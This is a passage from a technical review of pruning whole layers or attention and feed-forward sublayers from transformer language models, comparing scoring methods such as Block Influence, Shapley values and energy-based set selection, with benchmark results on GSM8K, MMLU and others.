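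They then tested each model on seven multiple-choice benchmarks and four generative ones: GSM8K (school maths), HumanEval+ and MBPP+ (programming), and XSum (summarisation). The table gives plain retention, in percent, for the models that were trained on self-generated Dolci answers after losing their least influential layers.

| Model | Multiple choice | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSum | Generative average |
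|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.9 | 25.9 | 38.9 | 29.8 | 87.6 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 39.0 | 75.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.5 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 39.8 | 86.1 | 46.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 82.1 | 39.5 | 50.9 | 71.5 | 6.6 | 42.1 |

Llama did best, retaining about 90% of its performance on multiple choice and 63% on generation. In the Alpaca run, the figures were 91.4% and 61.9%. Three of the models kept much of their summarisation performance, but Mistral lost almost all of its own while keeping most of its MBPP+ score. A single generative benchmark would have been misleading for any of these models.

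The multiple-choice figures do not correct for chance, which explains part of the gap between multiple choice and generation. Llama's average accuracy on the seven tests fell from about 64% to 59%, but random guessing would score about 32%, since two tests have two options and the others have four. With chance subtracted from both scores, Llama kept about 84% of its above-chance accuracy. This correction shrinks the gap by several points, to about 20.

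Llama kept an average of 86% of its generative performance with two of its 32 layers removed, 70% with six and 63% with eight. Removing about a quarter of the layers made it 1.3 times as fast.

Shrestha and colleagues also checked whether more training would close the gap. For Qwen, they trained all the weights instead of small added matrices, and in a separate run they used a million self-generated answers, about ten times as many as before. GSM8K retention rose from 33% to 46% in the first run and to 54% in the second. Losses on other tests offset these gains, so the generative average stayed between 47% and 48%.

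In their most targeted attempt, they trained every weight on GSM8K itself. The intact models wrote eight solutions to each problem in the training set, which gave 59,784 examples, and the shortened models trained on 90% of them for two passes. These are the best scores each model reached on the separate test problems.

| Model | Intact | Shortened, before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
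| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | not given in the main results | 11.3% |

Mistral's result is hard to interpret because only 43% of the solutions it trained on were correct. The figures were 86% for Llama and 94% for Qwen, so poor training data cannot explain most of their shortfall. The reported scores are also slightly inflated, because they are the highest the models reached on the test set during training.

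With the same number of layers removed by the same criterion, Llama scored 60.1% on GSM8K after training on the broader Dolci prompts, compared with 51.5% after training on GSM8K. Mistral also did better with Dolci, at about 18%. Shrestha and colleagues treat the GSM8K training as an especially favourable test, but the comparison with their own main experiment suggests that it was not. The GSM8K run used fewer than 7,500 different problems, which may be too narrow a set for repairing a model that has lost a quarter of its layers. Even 60.1% is well below the intact model's 79.3%.

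### Removing one layer at a time

Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Llama, Qwen and Mistral without any recovery training. Removing a few of the layers, including early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama, had little effect. Removing others sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and HumanEval+, and the depth of these layers differed by model and task. XSum scores were mostly stable. Song and colleagues found similar isolated weak points in Qwen3-8B, where removing one such layer cut GSM8K accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

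*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) suggests that shallow layers mostly store and retrieve knowledge and that deeper layers handle computation such as maths. The single-layer results fit this only loosely, because the layers whose removal disrupted arithmetic were near the middle of the stack in Llama and deeper in Qwen.

The drops may happen because the damaged model starts repeating itself. Shrestha and colleagues measured how often outputs repeated the same four-token sequences and found that repetition explains some failures but not most. Removing layer 2 of Qwen increased both repetition and the number of wrong answers, but the text stayed fluent near other sharp drops in Qwen and Llama. Without layer 24, Mistral solved problems as well as before but rambled on after each answer.

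### Whether small errors pile up

Men and colleagues attribute the gap between multiple-choice and generation results to accumulated errors. They offered this as speculation in the first version of their paper and more firmly in the second. A multiple-choice answer depends on a single comparison, but a written solution can run to hundreds of tokens, each building on the earlier ones. If a solution needs 100 tokens and each has a 99% chance of being right, the whole solution is right 37% of the time. At 98% per token, it is right 13% of the time. Real models can recover from some mistakes, so the calculation overstates the effect, but it shows how a loss too small to notice on one token could ruin a long answer.

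To counter this, they designed ShortGPT-gen. Prompt tokens skip the removed layers, as in ordinary ShortGPT, but every token that the model generates passes through all 32. In the layers that the prompt skipped, generated tokens still need keys and values from the prompt, so the method computes these from the prompt's state at the last layer that it did pass through. Removing nine layers from Llama-2-7B had these effects:

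| Test | Intact | Layers removed for all tokens | Layers skipped for prompt tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 15.69 | 1.60 | 14.71 |
| XSum | 18.54 | 11.13 | 14.88 |
| StrategyQA | 51.53 | 30.26 | 48.95 |

The results for Llama-2-13B are similar. It scores 28.89 on GSM8K intact, 2.35 with ten layers removed and 26.91 with ShortGPT-gen. StrategyQA adds little for the 7B model because its questions are yes/no and the intact model scores near chance. A score of 30 on such a test probably means that many outputs contained no readable answer.

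ShortGPT-gen works without training, but it does not make the model smaller, and it is weaker evidence for accumulated errors than it first appears. It restores the missing layers while the model writes its solution, so if those layers did arithmetic, GSM8K would recover whether or not small errors had been accumulating. The experiment does show that Llama-2 needs these layers much less while reading the prompt than while writing.

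A more direct test is to ask for a single token. Shrestha and colleagues gave models 200 arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, all with one-digit answers, and checked whether the correct digit was the most probable next token. Errors could not accumulate because the model had no earlier output to build on. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama still lowered accuracy substantially. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy across three models from 72.5% to 29%, and recovery training raised it only to 51.1%.

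For Qwen they also let the model write out its answer to the same sums:

| Qwen2.5 7B | First token | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96% | 80% |
| 7 of 28 layers removed | 37% | 22% |
| After recovery training | 74% | 59% |

Written-answer scores are about 15 points lower than first-token scores in every row. Removing the layers lowers both by nearly the same amount, 59 points on the first token and 58 on the written answer, so accumulated errors cannot be the main reason for the damage on this task. They may matter more on GSM8K, where solutions are much longer than the answer to one sum.

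The same pattern appears in code. Removing layer 23 from Qwen sharply increased the number of programs with mismatched brackets. Shrestha and colleagues then tested the models on 200 Python expressions, each missing only its final closing bracket, which could be round, square or curly. The intact Qwen supplied the right bracket 85% of the time, the shortened model 40% and the retrained model 49.5%. If the three types are equally common, a model that always used the same one would get 33%, so the shortened model had lost nearly all of its ability to keep track of which type of bracket was open.

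These skills are only part of what GSM8K requires. In one example, a shortened model set up a word problem correctly but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364. To see how common such errors were, Shrestha and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen and 100 from the shortened and retrained one. Errors in arithmetic alone rose from 14 to 23, a difference that could be due to chance in samples of this size. Errors in reasoning alone went from 67 to 66.

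Equal numbers in the two samples represent different numbers of errors on the full test, because the retrained model gets about 71% of the problems wrong and the intact one about 11%. When the samples are scaled up to the full test, reasoning errors rise from about 7% of all problems to 47%, and purely arithmetical errors from 1.5% to 16%. Most of the extra failures on GSM8K are therefore mistakes in working out what to calculate, which the sums and brackets tasks don't measure.

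## Removing whole layers

The basic experiment skips one layer at a time. The experimenter runs a test text through the intact model and records the loss, then repeats the run with only layer 0 skipped, then with only layer 1 skipped, and so on. Most papers count layers from 0, so the last layer of Llama-2-7B is layer 31. That model needs 33 runs, one for each of its 32 layers and one for the intact model. A plot of the loss against the position of the skipped layer shows which single layers can be removed with little increase in loss.

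There are about 28 million ways to remove nine layers from a 32-layer model, so testing them all is impractical. Most methods instead score each layer and delete those with the lowest scores. The shortened model then has to be tested, because removing several layers together can do much more damage than their individual scores suggest.

### One layer at a time

Men and colleagues plotted how removing each single layer affected the scores of Llama-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B, a model that focuses on Chinese. In both models, removing almost any one layer from the middle or later part of the stack had little effect. Removing one of the first layers, or the last, usually did more damage.

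Removing an early layer does a lot of damage partly because it changes the input to every layer after it. Removing the last layer also does a lot of damage, even though no layers follow it. On 100 passages from old books, removing it raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, which adds 0.56 to the loss per token. Removing the five least influential layers from the 4-bit copy of the same model added only 0.35. Nearly all the damage from removing the last layer came from losing its feed-forward sublayer, which Men and colleagues think acts as part of the step that turns the residual stream into token scores.

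These curves are flat in the middle partly because of what they measure. When Shrestha and colleagues tested models on writing out solutions to maths problems, some single layers near the middle mattered a great deal.

### Block Influence

Testing every layer by deletion takes one run per layer. Men and colleagues proposed a score that needs only one pass of the intact model over some calibration text. Block Influence measures how far a layer turns the residual stream. If $x_{l-1,i}$ is the stream for token $i$ as it enters layer $l$ and $x_{l,i}$ is the stream as it leaves,

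$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{x_{l-1,i}\cdot x_{l,i}}{\lVert x_{l-1,i}\rVert\,\lVert x_{l,i}\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A layer that leaves the direction unchanged scores 0, and one that rotates it by 90 degrees scores 1.

In this small example, a two-dimensional stream enters each of three layers as (4, 3). The last column gives an alternative score, relative magnitude, which is the length of the layer's update divided by the length of the layer's output.

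| Layer | Update | Output | Cosine | Block Influence | Relative magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (−1, 1) | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Q | (4, 3) | (8, 6) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| R | (−4, 2) | (0, 5) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

R is the layer to keep by both scores, but the two scores give different layers to delete first. Layer Q doubles the length of the stream without changing its direction, so by Block Influence it can be removed with no loss. Removing Q would still change the model. The next sublayer normalises its input, so its update would be the same with or without Q, but without Q that update would be added to a stream half as long and would change its direction more.

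With old books as calibration text, the nine layers of Llama-2-7B with the lowest Block Influence scores are, from lowest up, 27, 26, 25, 28, 24, 29, 23, 21 and 22, which form an unbroken run from 21 to 29. In Baichuan2-7B the nine lowest-scoring layers run from 22 to 30, and in the 40-layer Llama-2-13B the ten lowest run from 26 to 35. None of these sets includes the last layer, although the formula does not exclude it.

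Block Influence is less dependable on some newer models. *SimDiff* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it, with Wikipedia text for calibration, to remove between 2 and 12 layers from three models. Llama-2-7B got worse gradually, while Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed after losing a certain number of layers. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 62.8% on eight question-answering tests with all 32 layers, 52.8% with six removed, and 36.8% with eight removed.

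Chen and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from ignoring the size of a layer's update, as with layer Q. They combined the angle with size, which kept the average at 49.0% with eight layers removed. With twelve removed, the two versions of their score gave 38.8% and 41.2%, compared with 38.7% for Block Influence alone. Their method also tunes the balance between angle and size for each model by testing shortened models on Wikipedia text, so some of its advantage may come from directly measuring the damage from removing layers.

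### Simpler rules

Men and colleagues compared Block Influence with three other rules on the Llama 2 and Baichuan2 models. One was relative magnitude, which performed nearly as well as Block Influence. Another removed layers from the front of the model, where the single-layer curve shows the most damage. The third removed layers from the end, and it did well on MMLU, the four-option exam, but gave relatively poor perplexity. Much of that is probably because the rule deletes the last layer first, and removing that layer does so much damage by itself.

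Sparing the last layer gives a better version of the rule, and Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues tested it in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, which appeared in 2024 and became a conference paper in 2025. Their main method differs from Block Influence in scoring a whole stretch of layers at once. To remove $n$ layers, it compares the stream that enters layer $l$ with the stream that enters layer $l+n$, at the last token of each text:

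$$d(l, n) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{x_l \cdot x_{l+n}}{\lVert x_l\rVert\,\lVert x_{l+n}\rVert}$$

It then deletes the stretch with the smallest angle. For a single layer this is nearly the same as Block Influence, but for several layers the two can differ widely. Suppose one layer turns the stream by 16 degrees, from (4, 3) to (3, 4), and the next layer turns it back. Each has a Block Influence of 0.04, yet the angle across the pair is zero. If three layers instead each turn the stream by 16 degrees in the same direction, the total is 49 degrees, which corresponds to a Block Influence of 0.34, more than eight times that of any one layer.

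Gromov and colleagues applied the method to seven models with 32 to 80 layers, from the Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. After each deletion, they briefly fine-tuned the model with QLoRA on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text to help it recover. Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then dropped suddenly to chance. The drop came after they had removed 45 to 55% of the layers in the Llama 2 models, about 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. In Llama-2-70B, it came between 40% and 50%, or 32 to 40 of the 80 layers. Accuracy curves on BoolQ, a yes/no reading test, were similar.

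Without recovery training, the loss on web text rose sharply at about the same point as MMLU accuracy collapsed. With recovery training, it rose slowly and steadily, and in Llama-2-70B it kept doing so until at least 80% of the layers were gone. Some of the recovery-trained models therefore predicted text fairly well while answering MMLU questions at chance. By contrast, the 4-bit Llama-2-7B kept its MMLU score while its perplexity rose fivefold.

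The simple rule of deleting the deepest layers other than the last did badly on Llama-2-70B before recovery training. After recovery training, it nearly matched the angle method on MMLU, BoolQ and loss. Gromov and colleagues conclude that the training repairs the connection between the remaining layers and does not teach the model new facts. The result also suggests that choosing exactly the right deep layers matters much less once a model gets recovery training.

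The finding that half the layers could be removed applies to the largest Llama 2 model, on question answering, after recovery training. The same model got worse on GSM8K, a school maths test, and HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, as soon as any layers were removed. Its accuracy on MMLU remained robust even when it had to write out its reasoning before answering. The effect of removing layers therefore depended on the subject of the questions as well as the answer format.

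### Why the scores do not add up

Write $\Delta(S)$ for the increase in loss after removing a set of layers $S$. A method that sorts layers by single-layer scores implicitly assumes that the damage from a set is about the sum of the damage from its members. For two layers $a$ and $b$, that would mean

$$\Delta(\{a, b\}) \approx \Delta(\{a\}) + \Delta(\{b\})$$

The assumption often fails.

The toy transformer with two layers, $M_1$ and $M_2$, shows why. Its output is a sum of four terms, and one of them, $x M_1 M_2 W_U$, needs both layers. Deleting either layer destroys this term, so adding up the effects of the two separate deletions counts its loss twice, while deleting both layers destroys it only once. In a real model, the sum can be larger or smaller than the damage from removing both layers. If two layers do the same job, each looks dispensable while the other is present, so removing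 both does much more damage than the sum suggests.

In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity on short excerpts from books after different deletions. The table shows the results.

| Layers removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 27 | 14.98 |
| 10 | 14.99 |
| 11 | 15.02 |
| 27 and 10 | 15.45 |
| 10 and 11 | 15.43 |

Layers 27 and 10 do the least damage when removed singly, but the least damaging pair to remove is 10 and 11. Retesting the remaining layers after deleting layer 27 does not lead to this pair, because layer 10 is still the best one to delete next. However, the difference between the two pairs is tiny, and the calibration text consisted of ten excerpts of at most 128 tokens, so a different sample might reverse it. The example shows that the best pair to remove need not contain the best single layer, but it doesn't show that the difference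 matters in practice.

Larger sets give clearer evidence. Ding and colleagues treat the layers as players in a cooperative game and give each one its Shapley value, a standard way to divide a team's winnings. A layer's value is the average improvement it makes when it joins a random set $S_q$ of other layers:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left[u(S_q \cup \{i\}) - u(S_q)\right]$$

Here $u$ is the intact model's perplexity divided by the perplexity of a model that keeps only the given layers, so higher is better. An exact calculation for 32 layers would involve over four billion sets of layers. The researchers instead measured 8,000 randomly shortened models, trained a small network to predict $u$ from the list of layers kept, and used its predictions for another 80,000 sets. The predictions explained about 94% of the variation in $u$ among models that kept 18 to 30 layers, but 25%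 when most of the test models kept 16 layers or fewer.

The method selected layers 10, 11, 12, 18, 21, 23, 24, 25 and 27 when removing nine layers from Llama-2-7B. The next table compares its selections for this and other numbers of layers with those of Block Influence. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text. The intact model scored 41.8% on MMLU.

| Layers removed | Perplexity, Block Influence | Perplexity, Shapley | MMLU, Block Influence (%) | MMLU, Shapley (%) |
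|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7 | 14.7 | 35.1 | 36.6 |
| 6 | 36.4 | 18.9 | 25.9 | 29.6 |
| 9 | 82.0 | 24.6 | 38.1 | 27.3 |
| 12 | 158.0 | 38.1 | 33.3 | 23.7 |

Pruning by Shapley value gives far lower perplexity than pruning by Block Influence. But with nine or twelve layers removed, the Shapley-pruned models score close to chance on MMLU, while the Block Influence models keep much of their accuracy. The Block Influence scores are also erratic. The model is almost at chance with six layers removed, and removing three more raises its score by 12 points, which could not happen if the losses from removing single layers added up.

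SLEB, which deletes one layer at a time and rescores the rest after each deletion, achieved most of the Shapley method's perplexity gain over Block Influence with much less computation. With nine layers removed, perplexity was 27.5 for SLEB, 24.6 for the Shapley method and 82.0 for Block Influence. SLEB may come this close partly because the Shapley method still gives each layer a single score, averaged over many combinations, which cannot show that one layer is dispensable only if another stays.

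### Scoring sets of layers

Jansen, Rausch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization*, score whole sets instead. They multiply the output of both sublayers in layer $i$ by a number $\alpha_i$, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 if the layer is missing. One forward and backward pass over 2,048 samples of chat data gives, for each sample $s$, the rate $g_{s,i}$ at which the loss changes as $\alpha_i$ changes. The cost of removing a set $S$, which they call its energy, is then proportional to

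$$E(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} g_{s,i}\Bigr)^2$$

where $m$ is the number of samples. The inner sum brings in the interactions. Imagine two samples and three layers, whose rates are (1, −1) for layer A, (1, −1) for layer B and (−1, 1) for layer C. Each layer alone has an energy of 1. Removing A and B together gives 4, since their effects reinforce each other on both samples, while removing A and C gives 0 because the effects cancel. Physicists use the same mathematics to describe magnets whose atoms all influence each other, a model known as an Ising glass, and search methods developed for it can find sets with low energy.

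The formula has weaknesses. It extrapolates the effect of removing a layer completely from how the loss responds to weakening it slightly. It also squares the sum, so a set of layers whose removal seems likely to lower the loss on every sample looks as bad as one whose removal would raise it. Jansen and colleagues found that adding a term for the direction of the change made the results worse, so they left the term out.

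It took them about two days to find the exact best set of 8 layers to remove from the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, out of 29 billion possible sets. Removing 40 layers allows about $10^{23}$ sets, so they used an approximate search that takes seconds. This table compares the results with those of Block Influence, without any recovery training. All scores are percentages.

| Layers removed | MMLU, Block Influence | MMLU, energy | HellaSwag, Block Influence | HellaSwag, energy | GSM8K, Block Influence | GSM8K, energy |
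|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| 8 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 64.3 | 64.1 | 90.1 | 82.6 |
| 16 | 81.5 | 80.7 | 59.6 | 61.4 | 74.9 | 60.6 |
| 24 | 80.9 | 79.5 | 56.0 | 46.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 59.3 | 76.6 | 48.0 | 39.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 40 | 54.0 | 76.9 | 28.1 | 34.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When up to 24 layers were removed, the energy method's modelling of interactions between layers brought little benefit, and Block Influence often did better. When more were removed, the energy method kept MMLU within six points of the intact model's score, even with half the layers gone, where it beat Block Influence by 23 points. But with half its layers gone, the model scored only ten points above chance on HellaSwag and solved no GSM8K problems. The rise in GSM8K after removing eight layers probably comes from how the scoring script reads answers, since there is no obvious reason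 the shortened model would be better at arithmetic.

Results on smaller models are mixed. Removing 12 of the 40 layers of Qwen3-14B by energy left MMLU at 71.8%, against 61.6% for Block Influence, but recovery training cut the lead from ten points to three, and Block Influence then did better on four of the other five tests. When Jansen and colleagues removed half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the set ranked 18th by energy did better on several tests after recovery training than the set ranked first. It included layer 2, near the start of the model, and left out layer 17. This shows that a set of removed layers can be competitive even if it has a gap and includes an early layer. It doesn't disprove the assumption that good sets consist of consecutive layers, as they claim, because Block Influence still had the highest MMLU score of the methods they compared, 56.9% against 55.2%.

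### How the choice of test changes the choice of layers

Every method described so far uses some calibration text and some measure of damage. Kim, Yun and colleagues (*Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, 2026) asked how much these choices matter compared with the method used to search for a set of layers to remove. They removed seven or nine layers from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and ran seven search methods with two measures of damage, perplexity on web text and a task-based score that measures a margin between the likelihoods of answers to commonsense questions.

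The methods mostly removed a continuous run of layers from the middle to the later part of the model when they used perplexity as the measure, but removed layers scattered throughout the model when they used the task-based score. The next table shows the results of removing seven layers with the simplest search, which scores each layer separately and deletes the seven with the lowest scores. Perplexity is averaged over three sets of texts, and accuracy over six multiple-choice tests.

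| Model | Intact: perplexity | Intact: accuracy (%) | Chosen by perplexity: perplexity | Chosen by perplexity: accuracy (%) | Chosen by task score: perplexity | Chosen by task score: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.2 | 74.6 | 19.4 | 55.5 | 40.8 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 75.9 | 21.0 | 59.3 | 166.3 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.6 | 74.1 | 25.4 | 58.9 | 7,164.9 | 55.4 |

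The task-based score led to much higher perplexity in every model. It raised accuracy by only about three points in the Llama models and lowered it in Qwen3. The small gain in Llama does not make up for the higher perplexity, since a model with a perplexity of 166 predicts ordinary text very poorly. All the shortened models also lost much of their ability. Guessing would score about 38% on these tests, so the better of the two shortened Llama 3.1 models kept about 65% of the original model's advantage over chance.

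The paper's data support its subtitle's claim that calibration matters more than search for perplexity and for which layers are removed, but not for accuracy. Average accuracy changed by at most 5.8 points with the measure of damage and by up to 7.5 with the search method. Slower searches did not reliably do better. On Llama 3 8B with the task-based score, the simple search took nine minutes and reached 58.0% accuracy, the best search took 71 minutes and reached 60.9%, and the slowest took almost four hours and reached 60.1%.

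The perplexity result also does not hold for every model and method. Ding and colleagues used perplexity too, but the nine layers they chose from Llama-2-7B are not all consecutive, and three of them are as early as layers 10 to 12. When they scored the layers one at a time by perplexity, as in *Shortened LLaMA*, they got layers 21 to 29, the same run that Block Influence selects. For that model, the choice depended on how layers were combined, even with the same measure of damage.

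### A property of the model or of the test?

Kim, Yun and colleagues argue for a functional view of redundancy, in which a layer is redundant only relative to a measure of damage and a set of data. They contrast this with a structural view, in which redundancy is a fixed feature of a trained model and the redundant layers can be identified with a good score, whatever the test. Their evidence is that different measures picked different layers.

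The functional view is true by definition in one sense, since removing a layer can only be harmless according to some test. But the tests agree substantially in some cases, which would be unexpected if redundancy depended only on the test. Block Influence doesn't use the model's predictions, yet it selects the same nine layers of Llama-2-7B as the single-layer perplexity scores do. Most methods also avoid removing the first few layers, and few remove the last one unless they are removing half the model.

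The methods agree much less about the layers in between. To compare the seven search methods, Kim, Yun and colleagues used the Jaccard index, the number of layers that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Two sets of seven layers with five in common have an index of 5/9, or 0.56. With perplexity as the measure, the average index was 0.63 for the Llama models and 0.36 for Qwen3. When the methods removed nine layers from Qwen3, they chose 22 different layers between them, and no layer appeared in all seven sets. Two of those sets differed but gave average perplexities of 27.56 and 27.58. If several sets are almost equally good, there is no single set of redundant layers, even for a fixed test.

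Calibration data could matter as much as the measure. Jansen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used Block Influence to remove eight layers from a version of Llama-3.1-8B, then tested it on WinoGrande, a two-option test where chance is 50%. Accuracy fell from 73.7% to 67.2% for Jansen and colleagues, who calibrated on chat data, and from 73.9% to 54.3% for Chen and colleagues, who calibrated on Wikipedia text. The calibration text may explain only part of the gap, because only Jansen and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the model. Even so, a score that measured a fixed property of the model should be less sensitive to the calibration text than this.

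Kim, Yun and colleagues can't separate the two influences either, because they changed the measure and the data together. They also used one random seed and only 64 calibration samples per run. A cleaner experiment would choose layers by perplexity on the commonsense questions, and again by the task-based score on a different set of questions. If the scattered layers appeared in both, question answering would be a more likely explanation than the subject matter. If they appeared only with the commonsense questions, the layers would be dispensable for one kind of content, and the result would be weak evidence about other uses of the model.

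## Removing only the attention or the feed-forward half of a layer

Removing a whole layer deletes both its attention sublayer and its feed-forward sublayer. Researchers can also delete one and keep the other. Without its attention sublayer, layer $l$ computes

$$X_l = X_{l-1} + \mathrm{FFN}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(X_{l-1}))$$

Removing a layer's attention sublayer reduces depth, because it shortens the path from input to output by one step, but it also removes every head in the layer. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 160 sublayers and 5,120 heads. Deleting 40 attention sublayers shortens the path from 160 steps to 120 and removes 2,560 heads, half of the total. If the model still performs well, it may have had spare depth or spare heads, and this experiment alone doesn't show which.

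In their last-layer experiment on Llama-2-7B, Men and colleagues also removed each half separately.

| Deleted from the last layer | Perplexity | Added loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 | 0 |
| Attention sublayer | 7.65 | 0.01 |
| Feed-forward sublayer | 12.35 | 0.49 |
| Both | 13.37 | 0.56 |

All 32 heads of the last layer could go at almost no cost, though the last layer may not be typical.

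### Attention against feed-forward across whole models

He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, made the comparison on several models. They applied the Block Influence formula to each half of a layer:

$$S^{\mathrm{attn}}_l = 1 - \cos(X_{l-1},\, Y_l), \qquad S^{\mathrm{ffn}}_l = 1 - \cos(Y_l,\, X_l)$$

Here $Y_l$ is the residual stream between the attention and feed-forward sublayers. They scored every sublayer once, deleted the lowest-scoring ones in a single step and did not retrain the model afterward. The table gives Llama-2-70B's average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, with speed relative to the intact model in brackets.

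| Number removed | Whole layers | Feed-forward sublayers | Attention sublayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| 8 | 67.7 (1.14×) | 72.5 (1.05×) | 73.7 (1.12×) |
| 16 | 54.4 (1.30×) | 65.9 (1.08×) | 73.8 (1.21×) |
| 32 | 49.3 (1.67×) | 55.7 (1.17×) | 73.8 (1.35×) |
| 40 | – | – | 71.5 (1.48×) |
| 48 | – | – | 66.9 (1.62×) |

Guessing would score about 37.5% on these tests, so the model without half its attention sublayers kept about 93% of its advantage over chance. The whole-layer scores in the table look unusually low. Accuracy on MMLU, a four-option exam, fell to 29.3% with 16 layers removed, whereas Gromov and colleagues found no collapse in the same model, after recovery training, until they had removed at least 32. Attention removal may therefore outperform whole-layer removal by less than the table suggests.

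The published version, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (2026), reports that deleting half of Llama-3-70B's attention sublayers made it 43.4% faster and lowered its average accuracy on four tests from 75.1% to 73.3%. Smaller models tolerated fewer deletions. Llama-3-8B's average fell from 67.6% to 65.8% without 12 of its 32 attention sublayers, and to 55.4% without 16. Without 20, its MMLU score was below chance.

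He and colleagues also ranked both kinds of sublayer in one list and deleted the lowest-ranked first. The first 18 deletions in Llama-2-13B and the first 14 in Mistral 7B were all attention sublayers. With 31 sublayers removed, Llama-2-13B kept 90% of its MMLU score, or about 82% of its margin above chance.

To find out when this pattern appears, they scored checkpoints of MAP-Neo-7B, which its developers released for every 500 billion tokens of training. Attention sublayers had lower scores than feed-forward sublayers at every stage. The feed-forward scores rose gradually, while the attention scores changed much more slowly. These are similarity scores, not the results of deleting anything from the checkpoints.

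The 2026 version adds that attention redundancy is already evident in randomly initialised models. An untrained model can't do any task, so deleting any part of it doesn't hurt its performance. A low score in such a model means only that the attention update barely changes the direction of the residual stream, which could be a consequence of the design. He and colleagues attribute the small updates to sparse attention patterns, overly similar token representations and small attention outputs. A low score in a trained model might have the same causes, so a deletion test is needed to check whether the attention is redundant.

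### Equal numbers are not equal cuts

Feed-forward sublayers are larger than attention sublayers, especially in models whose query heads share keys and values. Deleting eight attention sublayers from Mistral 7B reduces it from 7.1 to 6.8 billion weights, while deleting eight feed-forward sublayers reduces it to 5.7 billion. Those eight feed-forward sublayers hold more weights than all 32 attention sublayers together. Comparing the deletion of equal numbers of sublayers therefore favours attention removal, because it removes fewer weights.

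*BlockPruner* (2024) instead compares the two at equal shares of the model removed, on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. Removing only attention sublayers did less damage than removing only feed-forward sublayers until about 17% of the model had been removed. In the 7B model, that is about 17 of the 32 attention sublayers, or eight or nine feed-forward sublayers. The larger size of feed-forward sublayers therefore explains some of the gap in He and colleagues' tables but not all of it, at least for moderate cuts.

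Removing attention is the better choice when speed matters more than memory. Attention's computation grows with the square of the text's length, and *GatePrune* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) reports that attention takes twice as long to run as the feed-forward sublayer for texts of about 3,000 tokens and three times as long for texts of about 7,000. Removing attention also shrinks the cache of keys and values. When Llama-2-13B processes 32 texts of 2,048 tokens at once, removing half of its attention sublayers cuts the cache from 52 to 26 gigabytes.

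The speed advantage of removing attention is smaller on short texts. Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, skipped sublayers in the last third of Llama-2-7B and timed the next token after a 50-token input. Skipping attention saved 21% of the time, skipping feed-forward sublayers saved 7%, and skipping both saved 33%.

They also measured accuracy, and their 13B results complicate the ranking:

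| Skipped in the last third of Llama-2-13B | HellaSwag (%) | MMLU (%) | Average of four tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.1 | 55.4 | 58.5 |
| Attention | 80.1 | 51.3 | 56.8 |
| Feed-forward | 56.9 | 53.4 | 48.2 |
| Both | 46.8 | 51.8 | 45.4 |

Removing attention did far less harm than removing feed-forward sublayers on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but slightly more harm on MMLU. The 7B model showed the same reversal. The test formats may be one reason, since MMLU usually requires the model to connect the right answer to its letter by moving information between tokens, while HellaSwag compares the probabilities of whole sentences. The reversal disappeared when Tyukin and colleagues skipped the same number of sublayers but left the last layer whole. The 13B model then scored 50.3% on MMLU with attention sublayers skipped and 20.4% with feed-forward sublayers skipped.

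### Which attention sublayers can go

*FinerCut* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) removed sublayers one at a time, each time deleting the candidate whose removal least changed the model's predicted probabilities on ten samples of Wikipedia text. Retesting all the remaining candidates after each deletion accounts for some of the interactions that one-time scores miss. The procedure took 27 minutes on Llama-2-7B, compared with one minute for Block Influence.

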